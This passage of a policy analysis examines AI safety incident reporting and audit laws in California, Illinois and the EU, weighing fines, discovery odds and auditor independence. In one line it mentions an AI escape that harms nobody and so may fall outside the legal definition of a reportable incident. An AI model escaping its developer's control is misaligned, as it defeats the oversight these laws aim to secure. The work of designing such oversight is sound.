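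Existing AI laws use parts of this approach. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals every year. But the law doesn't bar the state from using a report to build a case against the developer. Illinois separates reporting from enforcement less than California does, because developers must send each report to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency.

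Mandatory reporting can work if the law punishes concealment much more than the incident. Suppose a developer must pay a $1 million fine for an incident, whether it reports the incident or is caught hiding it. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, hiding the incident saves $800,000 on average. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for hiding an incident is more than five times the fine for a reported one. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the fine for hiding must be more than a hundred times as large.

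SB 53 sensibly punishes the failure to report a critical safety incident rather than the incident itself. But a report may still reveal that the developer broke its own framework, which can bring a fine. The attorney general could ease developers' worry about fines by announcing lower penalties for those that report promptly.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting does more good than harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Fear of having to report breaches may have led companies to improve their security. But where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies used the exemption to avoid reporting thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent in states that closed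 this loophole.

Fear of lawsuits matters too. In one survey, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in court. But doctors may not do what they said they would, and an AI company with competitors and investors may behave differently from doctors.

Confidential reports suit near misses, since nobody has suffered harm and officials mainly want to learn. Serious incidents call for mandatory reports with large penalties for lateness. The law should also punish wilful ignorance, or a developer can avoid both kinds of report by not looking for incidents. Illinois partly does this by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If a team notices the signs and its managers don't draw the obvious conclusion, the 72 hours may already have started.

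### Illinois's annual audits

An audit could make it harder for developers to remain ignorant and could help others find omissions. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this.

The law is much more specific about independence than the White House Accord. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security rules, such as a ban on copying or taking notes. The auditor's report must describe the developer's internal controls, any material deviations from the requirements, the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor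 examined.

The law is less clear about whether auditors must look for omitted incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Skadden, describes an audit of compliance with the whole act. But the law's text refers to the requirements of "this Section", which is Section 10 and covers safety frameworks, the reports developers publish with new models, and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15.

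An auditor could still find many omissions under Section 10. If a developer assessed a model for catastrophic risk and left a bad result out of its published summary, the auditor should find the omission by comparing the summary with the assessment. The framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. An auditor could reasonably ask for the incident records to check compliance.

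Another part of the act supports the broader reading. Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" that are at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois act. This suggests legislators thought their own audits covered incident reports. They could settle the question by changing "this Section" to "this Act".

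Even on the broader reading, auditors would have no duty to list every worrying event. Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident as California, so an escape that harmed nobody might not count. The auditor judges whether the developer "substantially complied", and so could treat a missing incident as minor. The developer also chooses the auditor and publishes a redacted copy of the report. The developer must explain its redactions, so readers should at least learn that something was removed.

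The penalties are too small to guarantee a thorough audit. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to have one can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If a good audit cost $2 million, paying the first fine would be cheaper.

The audits could have more effect in combination with European law. If an Illinois auditor published a finding that a developer had left out an incident, the AI Office could compare it with the developer's answers to the Office's questions. If this raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of hiding the incident from the AI Office would rise from $240 million to $600 million, while the expected cost of a single California violation would rise only from $200,000 to $500,000.
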